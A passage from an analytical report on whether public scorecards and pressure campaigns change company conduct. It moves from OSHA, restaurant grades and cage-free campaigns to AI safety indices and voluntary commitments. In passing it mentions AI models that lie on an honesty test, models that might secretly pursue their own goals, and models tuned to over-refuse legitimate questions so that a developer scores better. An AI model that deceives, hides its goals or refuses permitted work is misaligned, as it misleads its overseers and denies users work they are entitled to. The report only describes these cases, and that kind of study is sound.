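The evidence is weaker for the facilities that OSHA named. Facilities with penalties above the threshold had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than those with penalties below it, but the sample was small. When Johnson left out inspections triggered by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference fell to 0.6 and was no longer statistically significant. A company that OSHA has just inspected and fined already has strong reasons to improve, so publicity may add little.

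Johnson's results make the comparison in *Actionable Auditing* harder to interpret. If naming one company makes its competitors improve too, comparing named and unnamed companies will understate the campaign's effect, and may miss it altogether. Johnson avoided this by comparing the neighbours of publicised facilities with the neighbours of facilities that had narrowly escaped publicity. Amazon and Kairos had no such counterparts, because the whole facial analysis industry could read the same article in the *New York Times*.

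The effect also depended on how many of an area's inspected workplaces had unions before the policy began. A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at facilities within ten kilometres where unions were common, but had no effect where they were rare. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers an argument for safer conditions, but managers listen only if the workers have some bargaining power.

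The effect was at least twice as large in places served by small newspapers, which were more likely than large ones to report a press release. Local newspapers have since declined, but in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson suggested that social media might partly replace them. He mentioned that workers at Google and Starbucks were already using it to publicise their employers' bad practices.

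Unlike a watchdog group, OSHA can send inspectors into a workplace, and its findings carry the authority of the government. An employer who reads about a neighbour's fine might also conclude that inspectors are in the area. Johnson tested a version of this explanation by checking whether neighbours fixed only the kinds of violation for which the publicised facility was penalised. Those kinds and other kinds both fell by 0.22 per inspection. Since the publicised kinds were less common to begin with, they fell by more in percentage terms (25% against 15%), so some employers may have been learning what OSHA was looking for. But many were clearly doing more than that, because other violations fell too.

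### Good and bad environmental ratings

Private organisations can also influence companies by rating them. KLD Research & Analytics rated companies for investors who wanted to avoid the socially irresponsible ones. It had no legal powers, so it resembles the publisher of an AI scorecard more than OSHA does.

*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) predicted that companies with poor environmental ratings would respond most, especially if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain. It found that poorly rated companies improved more than others. The ratings may not have caused all of that improvement, because a company that has had an unusually bad year tends to look better the next year whether or not anyone rates it. Comparing the poorly rated companies with unrated ones that polluted just as much partly guards against this mistake.

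The sociologists Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley later studied the same agency, tracking the toxic emissions of companies that KLD began to rate between 2001 and 2004 and of companies that remained unrated. Being rated prompted companies to clean up regardless of the rating they got, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters*. Sharkey and Bromley also found that whether companies responded when KLD rated more of their peers depended on local regulation and competition. Like Johnson's neighbours, unrated companies may therefore be a poor comparison group, because the ratings may affect them too.

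Less encouragingly, a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, found that companies that received a favourable rating went on to perform worse (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, 2022). The two findings come from different periods, so both could be right. But an AI company that gets the best grade in its industry might well decide it has done enough, particularly if that grade is mediocre.

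### Restaurant grades and a result that did not last

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, which Fung and colleagues treated as a model of successful disclosure, began with an exposé. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens over three evenings. The county's supervisors responded a month later by voting unanimously to require restaurants to post grades in their windows. The rule took effect in January 1998 and put lasting pressure on the restaurants.

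Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 of the county's restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They could compare the same restaurants before and after the rule, and they could compare cities because those within the county adopted it at different times. They concluded that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene had no visible effect on its revenue. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B.

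In cities that had not yet adopted the rule, inspectors still issued a card but restaurants could choose whether to display it. Hygiene improved there almost as much, perhaps because customers assume the worst of a restaurant that displays no card, as the unravelling argument predicts. Jin and Leslie warned that restaurants may instead have expected the rule to reach their city soon. Both explanations could apply to AI companies, but only if there were a standard card. In Los Angeles, an official inspector filled in the same form for every restaurant, so diners could see at once what was missing.

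The study became famous for another finding, that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that this finding does not hold up with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen as the outbreak faded, with or without the cards.

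The correction also weakens the evidence that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie had recognised that scores might rise because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business, and they used the fall in illness to argue that hygiene had in fact improved. Without that fall, leniency could again explain the higher scores. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start of the programme to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard. That could mean much better hygiene, easier grading or both.

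### Hospitals that avoided sick patients

Public grades can also make people worse off. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart bypass surgery. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see risks that the adjustment missed. A surgeon could therefore improve a score by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

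In 2003 the economists David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared elderly heart patients in the two states with patients elsewhere. They concluded that the report cards had led doctors and hospitals to avoid sicker patients, and that patients' health had got worse overall, at least in the short run. The sickest patients suffered most. Jin and Leslie cite an earlier version of this work as an example of information that may reduce welfare.

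This goes further than the multitasking problem, in which people neglect whatever nobody measures, because the surgeons could improve the measured result itself without doing the job any better. An AI developer could do something similar if a scorecard counted how often its model gave dangerous answers. The easiest way to improve its score would be to make the model refuse more questions, including those from doctors and security researchers with good reasons to ask. Graders could make this harder by also testing whether the model answers legitimate questions on the same subjects.

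### Cage-free eggs

People who want to pressure AI companies often model their campaigns on those of animal welfare groups. Groups such as The Humane League ask a food company to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If negotiation fails, they turn to petitions, protests and bad publicity. Other groups, such as Compassion in World Farming, work more closely with the industry, so a company under pressure can also deal with a friendlier group.

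Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of this work, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies on animal welfare in roughly a decade. By about 2023, almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free as promised, 88% of those whose deadlines had passed. Of the world's largest food companies, 75% were publicly reporting their progress.

The 88% covers only the cage-free promises that had already come due, about 1,100 in all, and the companies that found the change easiest may have set the earliest deadlines. Bollard's figures also include no comparison with companies that nobody had targeted. Some food companies would have switched anyway, because California and several other states were banning the sale of eggs from caged hens, so the figures make the campaigns look more effective than they were. But some companies that were never targeted probably switched because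 they feared being next, so a comparison with untargeted companies would make the campaigns look less effective than they were.

Still, a fulfilment rate like this is strong evidence against the idea that companies under pressure make promises only to get rid of campaigners. The details of the promises help explain the rate, since "cage-free" has a definition that a certifier can check and each promise had a date. Companies much prefer to say they are "committed to animal welfare", which nobody can hold them to.

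Campaigners who wanted chicken producers to use healthier, slower-growing breeds did not know exactly which breeds to ask for, since the research was unfinished. So they got companies to promise to use whatever breeds a particular certifier later approved. AI campaigners face a similar problem because experts still disagree about which safety tests a company should run. Campaigners could ask companies to accept the tests that a trusted outside body eventually chooses. The system of recognised AI auditors that California set up in 2026 might supply such a body, though it would first have to earn that trust.

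### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The successful campaigns mostly asked for changes that companies could afford. Raji and Buolamwini found that the facial analysis companies could reduce their worst errors within seven months, and the fix made their products more accurate overall. Cage-free eggs raise the price of one ingredient for a food company by perhaps 10 or 20%. AI companies face similar demands, such as publishing a missing system card or fixing a fault that annoys paying customers.

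Persuading a company to delay a powerful model is harder. A former Humane League campaigner who had begun to look into AI argued that the losses from falling behind in the AI race might have no upper limit. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, Google treated it as an emergency, even though Google had more than 90% of the web search market. A company that reacts this way to a competitor's product is unlikely to delay its own by several months because of bad publicity.

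One reply is that the race also makes companies more vulnerable, since a campaign that delayed a developer by even a few months could seriously harm it. The campaigner came to accept this. But this vulnerability helps only campaigners who can cause a delay, for example by persuading engineers to leave or a court to intervene.

Outsiders can measure the results of only some demands. Anyone with an account can test whether a released chatbot gives biased answers or helps with a crime, then repeat the test on the next version. The *Gender Shades* auditors worked in essentially this way. The method would not work for a company's internal safeguards, and AI campaigns have no equivalent of OSHA's inspectors to examine those.

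Chatbot users can switch companies easily, but they get much less help choosing than diners in Los Angeles did, because they see nothing like a grade card when they open the app.

Staff may be the most promising audience. Johnson found that publicity worked only where workers had bargaining power, and skilled AI researchers have a lot of it even without a union, because rival companies want to hire them. This helps a campaign only if the researchers share its aims. Employees with valuable company shares may not want to damage their employer, and those who leave in protest may be replaced by people who care less.

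The few frontier developers follow one another closely, so a single well-publicised case could influence the whole industry. That should help campaigners, but it makes it harder for researchers to find a comparison group that the campaign hasn't affected. AI company scorecards usually grade all the leading developers, which leaves no unnamed group, and any developer that a campaign did leave out would still hear about it.

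It might be better to compare flaws instead of companies. Researchers could test every leading model for, say, 40 minor flaws and report all of them privately to the developers. They could then publish a randomly chosen 20 immediately and the rest six months later, re-testing the models just before the second publication. If the companies had fixed more of the published flaws than the unpublished ones, publicity would be the likely reason, because they had known about all 40 from the start. The developers would have to be unsure whether the other 20 would ever be published, because otherwise they might fix those too in preparation. Researchers also could not responsibly use this method for seriously dangerous flaws, because chance would determine when the public was warned.

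## What repeated scorecards show

Scorecards usually grade every leading developer, and some are published repeatedly, so researchers can compare a company's latest grades with its earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. A summary of the third, the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), describes the aim as creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

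### How the AI Safety Index works

For the July 2026 edition, the institute graded nine companies in four steps:

1. It chose 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Existential safety means preparing to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
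2. It gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how they treat whistleblowers.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could base a grade on something that another largely ignored.
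4. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains equally.

The last step makes some indicators count much more than others. If a reviewer treats all the indicators in a domain as equally important, each of the four in existential safety is worth 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten in information sharing only 1/60.

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. It does not grade how much companies spend to protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The institute also campaigns for AI regulation, so companies may question its neutrality.

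### The July 2026 grades

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, well ahead of Meta in fourth place with 1.32. The French company Mistral, in its first appearance, came last with 0.33.

Readers can reproduce these scores only roughly. Anthropic's domain grades were C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing. On the American grade-point scale, the average is

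(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55,

which is 0.11 below the published score. The institute averages the reviewers' grades as numbers and only then converts them to letters, apparently rounding down. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), printed both the numbers and the letters. Anthropic's 2.67 for risk assessment appears there as a C+, which is worth 2.3, although it was only 0.03 short of a B-. An average of the letters will therefore usually be too low.

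Rounding can also make a trivial change look important. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

### Four editions compared

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
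| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The institute changed the test each time:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
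| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The trend depends heavily on which companies are counted. The average score of the six companies in all four editions rose from 1.25 in the first to a peak of 1.74 in December 2025, then fell to 1.63 in the fourth. The average of all graded companies barely changed, from 1.25 in the first edition to 1.27 in the fourth, because the institute had added three low-scoring companies in the meantime.

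Part of that improvement came from changes in the indicators. In 2024, the transparency domain included lobbying against safety laws. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) moved lobbying to the governance domain and added new subjects to the transparency domain, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. Anthropic's transparency grade rose from D+ to A- in seven months, and Google DeepMind's rose from D to B. Those increases account for at least two thirds of Anthropic's overall gain between the two editions and more than all of Google DeepMind's.

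The last two editions are easier to compare. The institute kept all 35 indicators and added two on current harms, one about major safety incidents and one about military use. Two reviewers left and one joined. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, but the top three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lost only 0.01 to 0.07 points. Replacing one of seven reviewers with somebody who marked every domain a full grade lower would reduce every company's score by more than that, about 0.14 points.

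Lower-ranked companies' scores seem to be noisier. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half. In December, the institute credited the company with contributing to safety standards and having more outspoken employees, but those changes hardly explain a swing that large. Four experts served on all four panels, and their grades alone would give a more reliable trend, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

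Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and its score went up by 0.22, but it would have finished fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the companies just above it in December all fell below that level. Meta did publish a more detailed safety framework, and it answered the survey for the first time. Whether a company answers is one of the indicators, so Meta earned some credit just for taking part.

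xAI went the other way, dropping from fourth place to seventh. It had answered the survey in all three earlier editions but did not answer this one. The domain letters suggest that roughly two thirds of its fall came from information sharing and governance, the domains where silence probably does most damage. Nearly half the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, which the institute grades under governance. xAI may have become less careful or only less communicative, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

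An overall score can also rise while performance in an important area gets worse. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C- between July and December 2025, although its overall score went up. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) attributes lower grades in that domain largely to "recent horrific incidents involving ChatGPT".

### What companies did about their grades

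The individual recommendations are more informative than the averages. In July 2025 the institute told each company how it could improve its score "with relatively modest effort". The July 2026 edition shows which companies had followed that advice.

| Recommendation in July 2025 | Companies that received it | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Only Anthropic had |
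| Publish or strengthen a safety framework | xAI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | xAI had published one; the others had not |
| Do more to assess risks, and publish the results | xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | Meta had done more testing; reviewers found "gaping holes" at xAI and little or nothing at the others |
| Publish a first plan for controlling AI as capable as people, or more so | All seven | Reviewers found no credible plan at any company |

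Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the best example of a company doing what the Index recommended. OpenAI had already shown that this was possible by publishing its own policy. By the December 2025 edition, Anthropic had given the institute more details and promised a public version, which it had released by a later edition. But SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect between those two editions, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not publish policies after receiving the same recommendation.

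The evidence on safety frameworks is weaker still. In December 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework. Meta and xAI had joined them by the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. But both had promised one at the Seoul summit, and the institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines. All five companies with frameworks are American or American-owned, while the three Chinese companies and Mistral have none. The Index put Z.ai and DeepSeek under much the same public pressure as xAI, so something other than that pressure probably explains why only xAI, of the three, has a framework.

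Laws may also have affected the grading. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gave its reviewers a background summary of what SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois require. Reviewers who knew that the law required a company to publish something might have given it less credit for doing so.

Z.ai and DeepSeek also test the unravelling argument, which is that companies will eventually fill in embarrassing blanks. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, promised at Seoul to publish a framework, and the institute reminded it of the promise in July 2025. The entry was still blank in July 2026, so a company can evidently tolerate being near the bottom of the table.

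At least one graded practice, the uplift trial, has become less common. An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people do something dangerous, such as plan a biological attack. The December 2024 edition lists trials or similar studies with human participants by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. By July 2025, Anthropic was the only company credited with such a trial on biological risks. In July 2026, no company had run an uplift trial on the model that the institute graded. These trials are slow and expensive, and companies now release models often, so complying has probably become more expensive. The July 2026 edition also records that four leading companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development.

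The change most clearly connected to the Index is that more companies have answered its survey. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI did. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. OpenAI answered in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in December 2025, and Meta in July 2026. No law requires companies to answer, and the only obvious reward is a better grade or reputation. The institute publishes the answers, so readers learn something too. But answering takes a company little effort, and it can stop at any time, as xAI did.

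### Stanford's transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run a similar project on openness instead of safety. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that people build other products on. The indicators cover whether a company discloses, for example, what data it trained the model on, how it tested for risks and how many people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition and compares it with the first two.

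| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that submitted reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Not requested | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is some of the best evidence that a scorecard can change what AI companies disclose. The researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains most of the 21-point rise. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. Because the new information appeared in reports written for the index, it is hard to attribute its release to a law or a competitor, though some companies might eventually have published it elsewhere.

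Not all of the new information was valuable. Several companies earned points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data. The researchers later decided that the original indicators had been too easy to satisfy, since a company could score a point for saying that its language model could do "text generation".

They therefore made the 2025 edition stricter. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new, so the 17-point fall in the average does not show that companies disclosed 17% less. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the average would have been about 49.

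Some of the decline was real, though. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not for the model scored in 2025. Companies also became less willing to help. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to other businesses.

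The 2025 procedure offers a better test of the scorecard's effect than the yearly averages do. The researchers sent each company its draft scores and discussed them with it over the following weeks. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. The indicators and graders stayed the same, and there was little time for anything else to change. Some of the increase came from companies pointing out information that the researchers had missed, so the effect on disclosure itself was smaller than 9.7 points. The increase still suggests that a scorecard has the most influence just before publication, when a company can still improve its grade.

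Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a scorecard may bring the worst performers up to the average and then produce no further improvement unless the graders keep raising the standard, which makes it harder to tell whether anyone has improved.

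The index has influenced legislators as well as companies. Wan and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress both drew on the 2023 edition. A law based on a scorecard could eventually change more than the scorecard does directly, but anyone comparing grades would then credit the law rather than the scorecard.

### Investors, smaller scorecards and the cost of keeping going

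Investors can use a scorecard to decide which companies to approach. A coalition of investors based its campaign for companies to publish AI principles on work by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental performance. Of the 44 companies the coalition targeted, 19 did so, a respectable 43%. Investors have more power over a company than most watchdogs do, and principles are among the easiest things for a company to publish. Many companies were also writing AI principles during these years, so the figure means little unless we know how many similar companies published them without any investor asking.

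SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Its ratings are useful because they concentrate on one kind of document, but they are not fully independent of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the Index's safety frameworks domain, and its reviewers only assign the grades. If both scorecards showed a company improving, their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ratings.

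AI Lab Watch was a detailed scorecard of what companies were doing to prevent catastrophic risks. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, said at its launch that it was not on track to get attention, and he stopped maintaining it in September 2025. A scorecard that few people read can't put much direct pressure on a company. The AI Safety Index gets more publicity. Kulp reported in Fortune (*It's 'kind of jarring'*, December 2025) that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst grades possible, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the July 2026 edition.

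The institute used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research as evidence for the Index, so Stein-Perlman's work indirectly influenced grades that many more people saw. Once updates to the list stopped, the institute had to add newer research itself. The institute's newsletter *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* also shared SaferAI's ratings with more than 44,000 subscribers.

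Scorecards take a lot of work to maintain. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. The team tried using an AI agent to search for disclosures by six companies. For five of them, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on more indicators than the reverse. It also returned irrelevant material that experts had to filter out. Agents have improved considerably since then, so maintaining a scorecard may now be much easier for a small group.

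### How to find out whether scorecards work

Scorecards have fairly clearly led companies to give graders more information. They may have encouraged Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy and Meta to do more testing, but both companies had other reasons to act. There is little sign that bad grades have made companies do anything that would seriously slow them down.

An inexpensive first step would be to improve comparisons over time. Whenever graders change their indicators, they could score every company on both the old and new sets for one edition to show how much of the change in scores came from the new indicators. They could also ask new reviewers to regrade some evidence from an earlier edition. If the new panel graded DeepSeek's 2025 evidence much lower than the old panel had, readers would know that the difference came from the change in reviewers.

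Neither step would show what caused a real improvement. Graders could test this by randomising which requests they publish, much as researchers could with flaws in models. The Future of Life Institute could draw up ten worthwhile requests for each of the nine companies it grades, publish a randomly chosen five and leave the other five with a third party. A year later it would check all 90. If companies had met 15 of the 45 published requests and 5 of the 45 unpublished ones, the difference of 10 would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of publishing, because laws and competition would affect both groups about equally.

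The design has some weaknesses. It includes only nine companies, and any company that decided to improve everything would meet published and unpublished requests alike, which would hide part of the effect. As with dangerous flaws, the institute could not responsibly hold back anything urgent. If it could check whether companies met the requests only by reading what they publish, the experiment would mostly measure disclosure. The institute would need evidence from people who can look inside the companies to measure their actual practices. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which could provide some of that evidence if the auditors' findings become public.

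## Checks on whether companies kept their promises

A company can dispute a scorecard's standards more easily than its own promises. But anyone who checks a promise has to decide what would count as keeping it, and then find evidence from outside the company. Both steps were difficult for the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked companies against all eight commitments. They covered sixteen companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, eight more that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House's wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company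 keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 decisions. Two of the four researchers made each decision independently, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and all four discussed any disagreements. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 decisions, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the commitments evidently left a lot of room for judgement. For instance, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

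OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%) and Apple last with 4 (13%). The average was about 53%, which is slightly inflated because half of the companies make no audio or image models and automatically got all four points for marking AI-generated content. Without those four indicators, the average falls to about 47%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most scored zero, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its summary reports an average of 17% and lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero. Its results table gives Palantir full marks, which leaves ten companies with zero and raises the average to 23%.

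The study measures disclosure, so a company that scores zero for weight security may still protect its weights. Suppose two companies each earn 15 points on the other 27 indicators. The first keeps its weights on isolated machines, watches for insider theft and restricts access, but discloses none of this. It gets none of the three points for weight security and scores 50% overall. The second publishes a detailed account of the same three measures but doesn't carry them out. It gets all three points and scores 60%, despite being less secure.

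Adobe scored zero on weight security, each time with the explanation "No relevant evidence found". Outsiders can't tell from this whether its security is good. The researchers acknowledge that silent companies may be keeping their promises. They still think it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, since the companies made the commitments publicly and can raise their scores by publishing more.

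The study comes closest to measuring compliance on public reporting, the one commitment in which companies promised to publish something. A company that publishes nothing has broken that promise. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a commitment had changed anything, because a company may have promised what it was already doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. They could test this by scoring the documents that each company had published before it signed.

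An earlier, much less formal check suggests that yes-or-no indicators can also overstate compliance. A year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The companies had promised rewards for outsiders who found flaws in their systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered them but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that even a programme with large gaps arguably complied, because the promise was so vague.

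### Who met the Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until 10 February 2025 to publish a safety framework, and nine of the sixteen original signatories met the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collects the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which shows which of the other seven had published one by December 2025.

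| Result | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft by the deadline and a fuller version six months later | xAI |
| Published something that METR does not count as a full framework | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published no framework by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

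Four more companies joined later. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

METR does not grade the documents and warns that listing one is not an endorsement. The Midas Project (2025) did grade them, and nine days after the deadline it announced that ten of the sixteen companies had failed to meet every component of the commitment. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta published on time but was still among the ten. A journalist could therefore report that most companies had kept their promise or that most had broken it, depending on the tracker.

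A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from SaferAI, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to find out what each company had agreed to do. The criteria come from risk management in other dangerous industries, so a company could do everything it promised at the Seoul summit and still score badly.

The Midas Project followed xAI particularly closely. Gallagher wrote in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders. xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it. The Midas Project pointed this out at the time, and Çelebi (2025) covered the criticism in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The fuller version appeared in August. The publicity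 may have hurried xAI, but Mistral and Zhipu AI were on the same trackers and published nothing.

### Checking conduct against a framework

Outsiders can check a company's models against its published framework, most easily when the framework commits the company to a number. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not release a model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test of model honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

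xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI may have made this model more honest, or it may have adjusted the model until it passed. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had already objected that a test like this misses the most important danger, which is a model that generally behaves well while secretly pursuing goals of its own.

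Google had made a looser promise, to do new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the old ones still applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had done additional safety evaluations. A week later Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

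The Midas Project's questions got Google to disclose that it had done more testing, but not what the tests found. Google had probably planned to publish the model card anyway. It's also unclear whether Google broke its rule, because the rule did not define a "material" increase. Cases like these make companies with precise rules look worse than companies with vague ones. xAI's framework was weak in many ways, but its limit was clear enough that anyone could see when xAI had exceeded it.

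### The withdrawn pledges to pause

The most demanding promises in the frameworks were to stop developing a model that had become too dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve frameworks and found that eight, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, set conditions for halting development. Axios reported that by July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index had concluded that all four companies had weakened or eliminated those pledges, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

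Anthropic made the clearest change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities before particular safeguards were in place. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it dropped that commitment and promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

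Gallagher gives two explanations from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

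OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework allowed further development only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower, which ruled out those in the top category, "critical". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the danger, and announce the decision.

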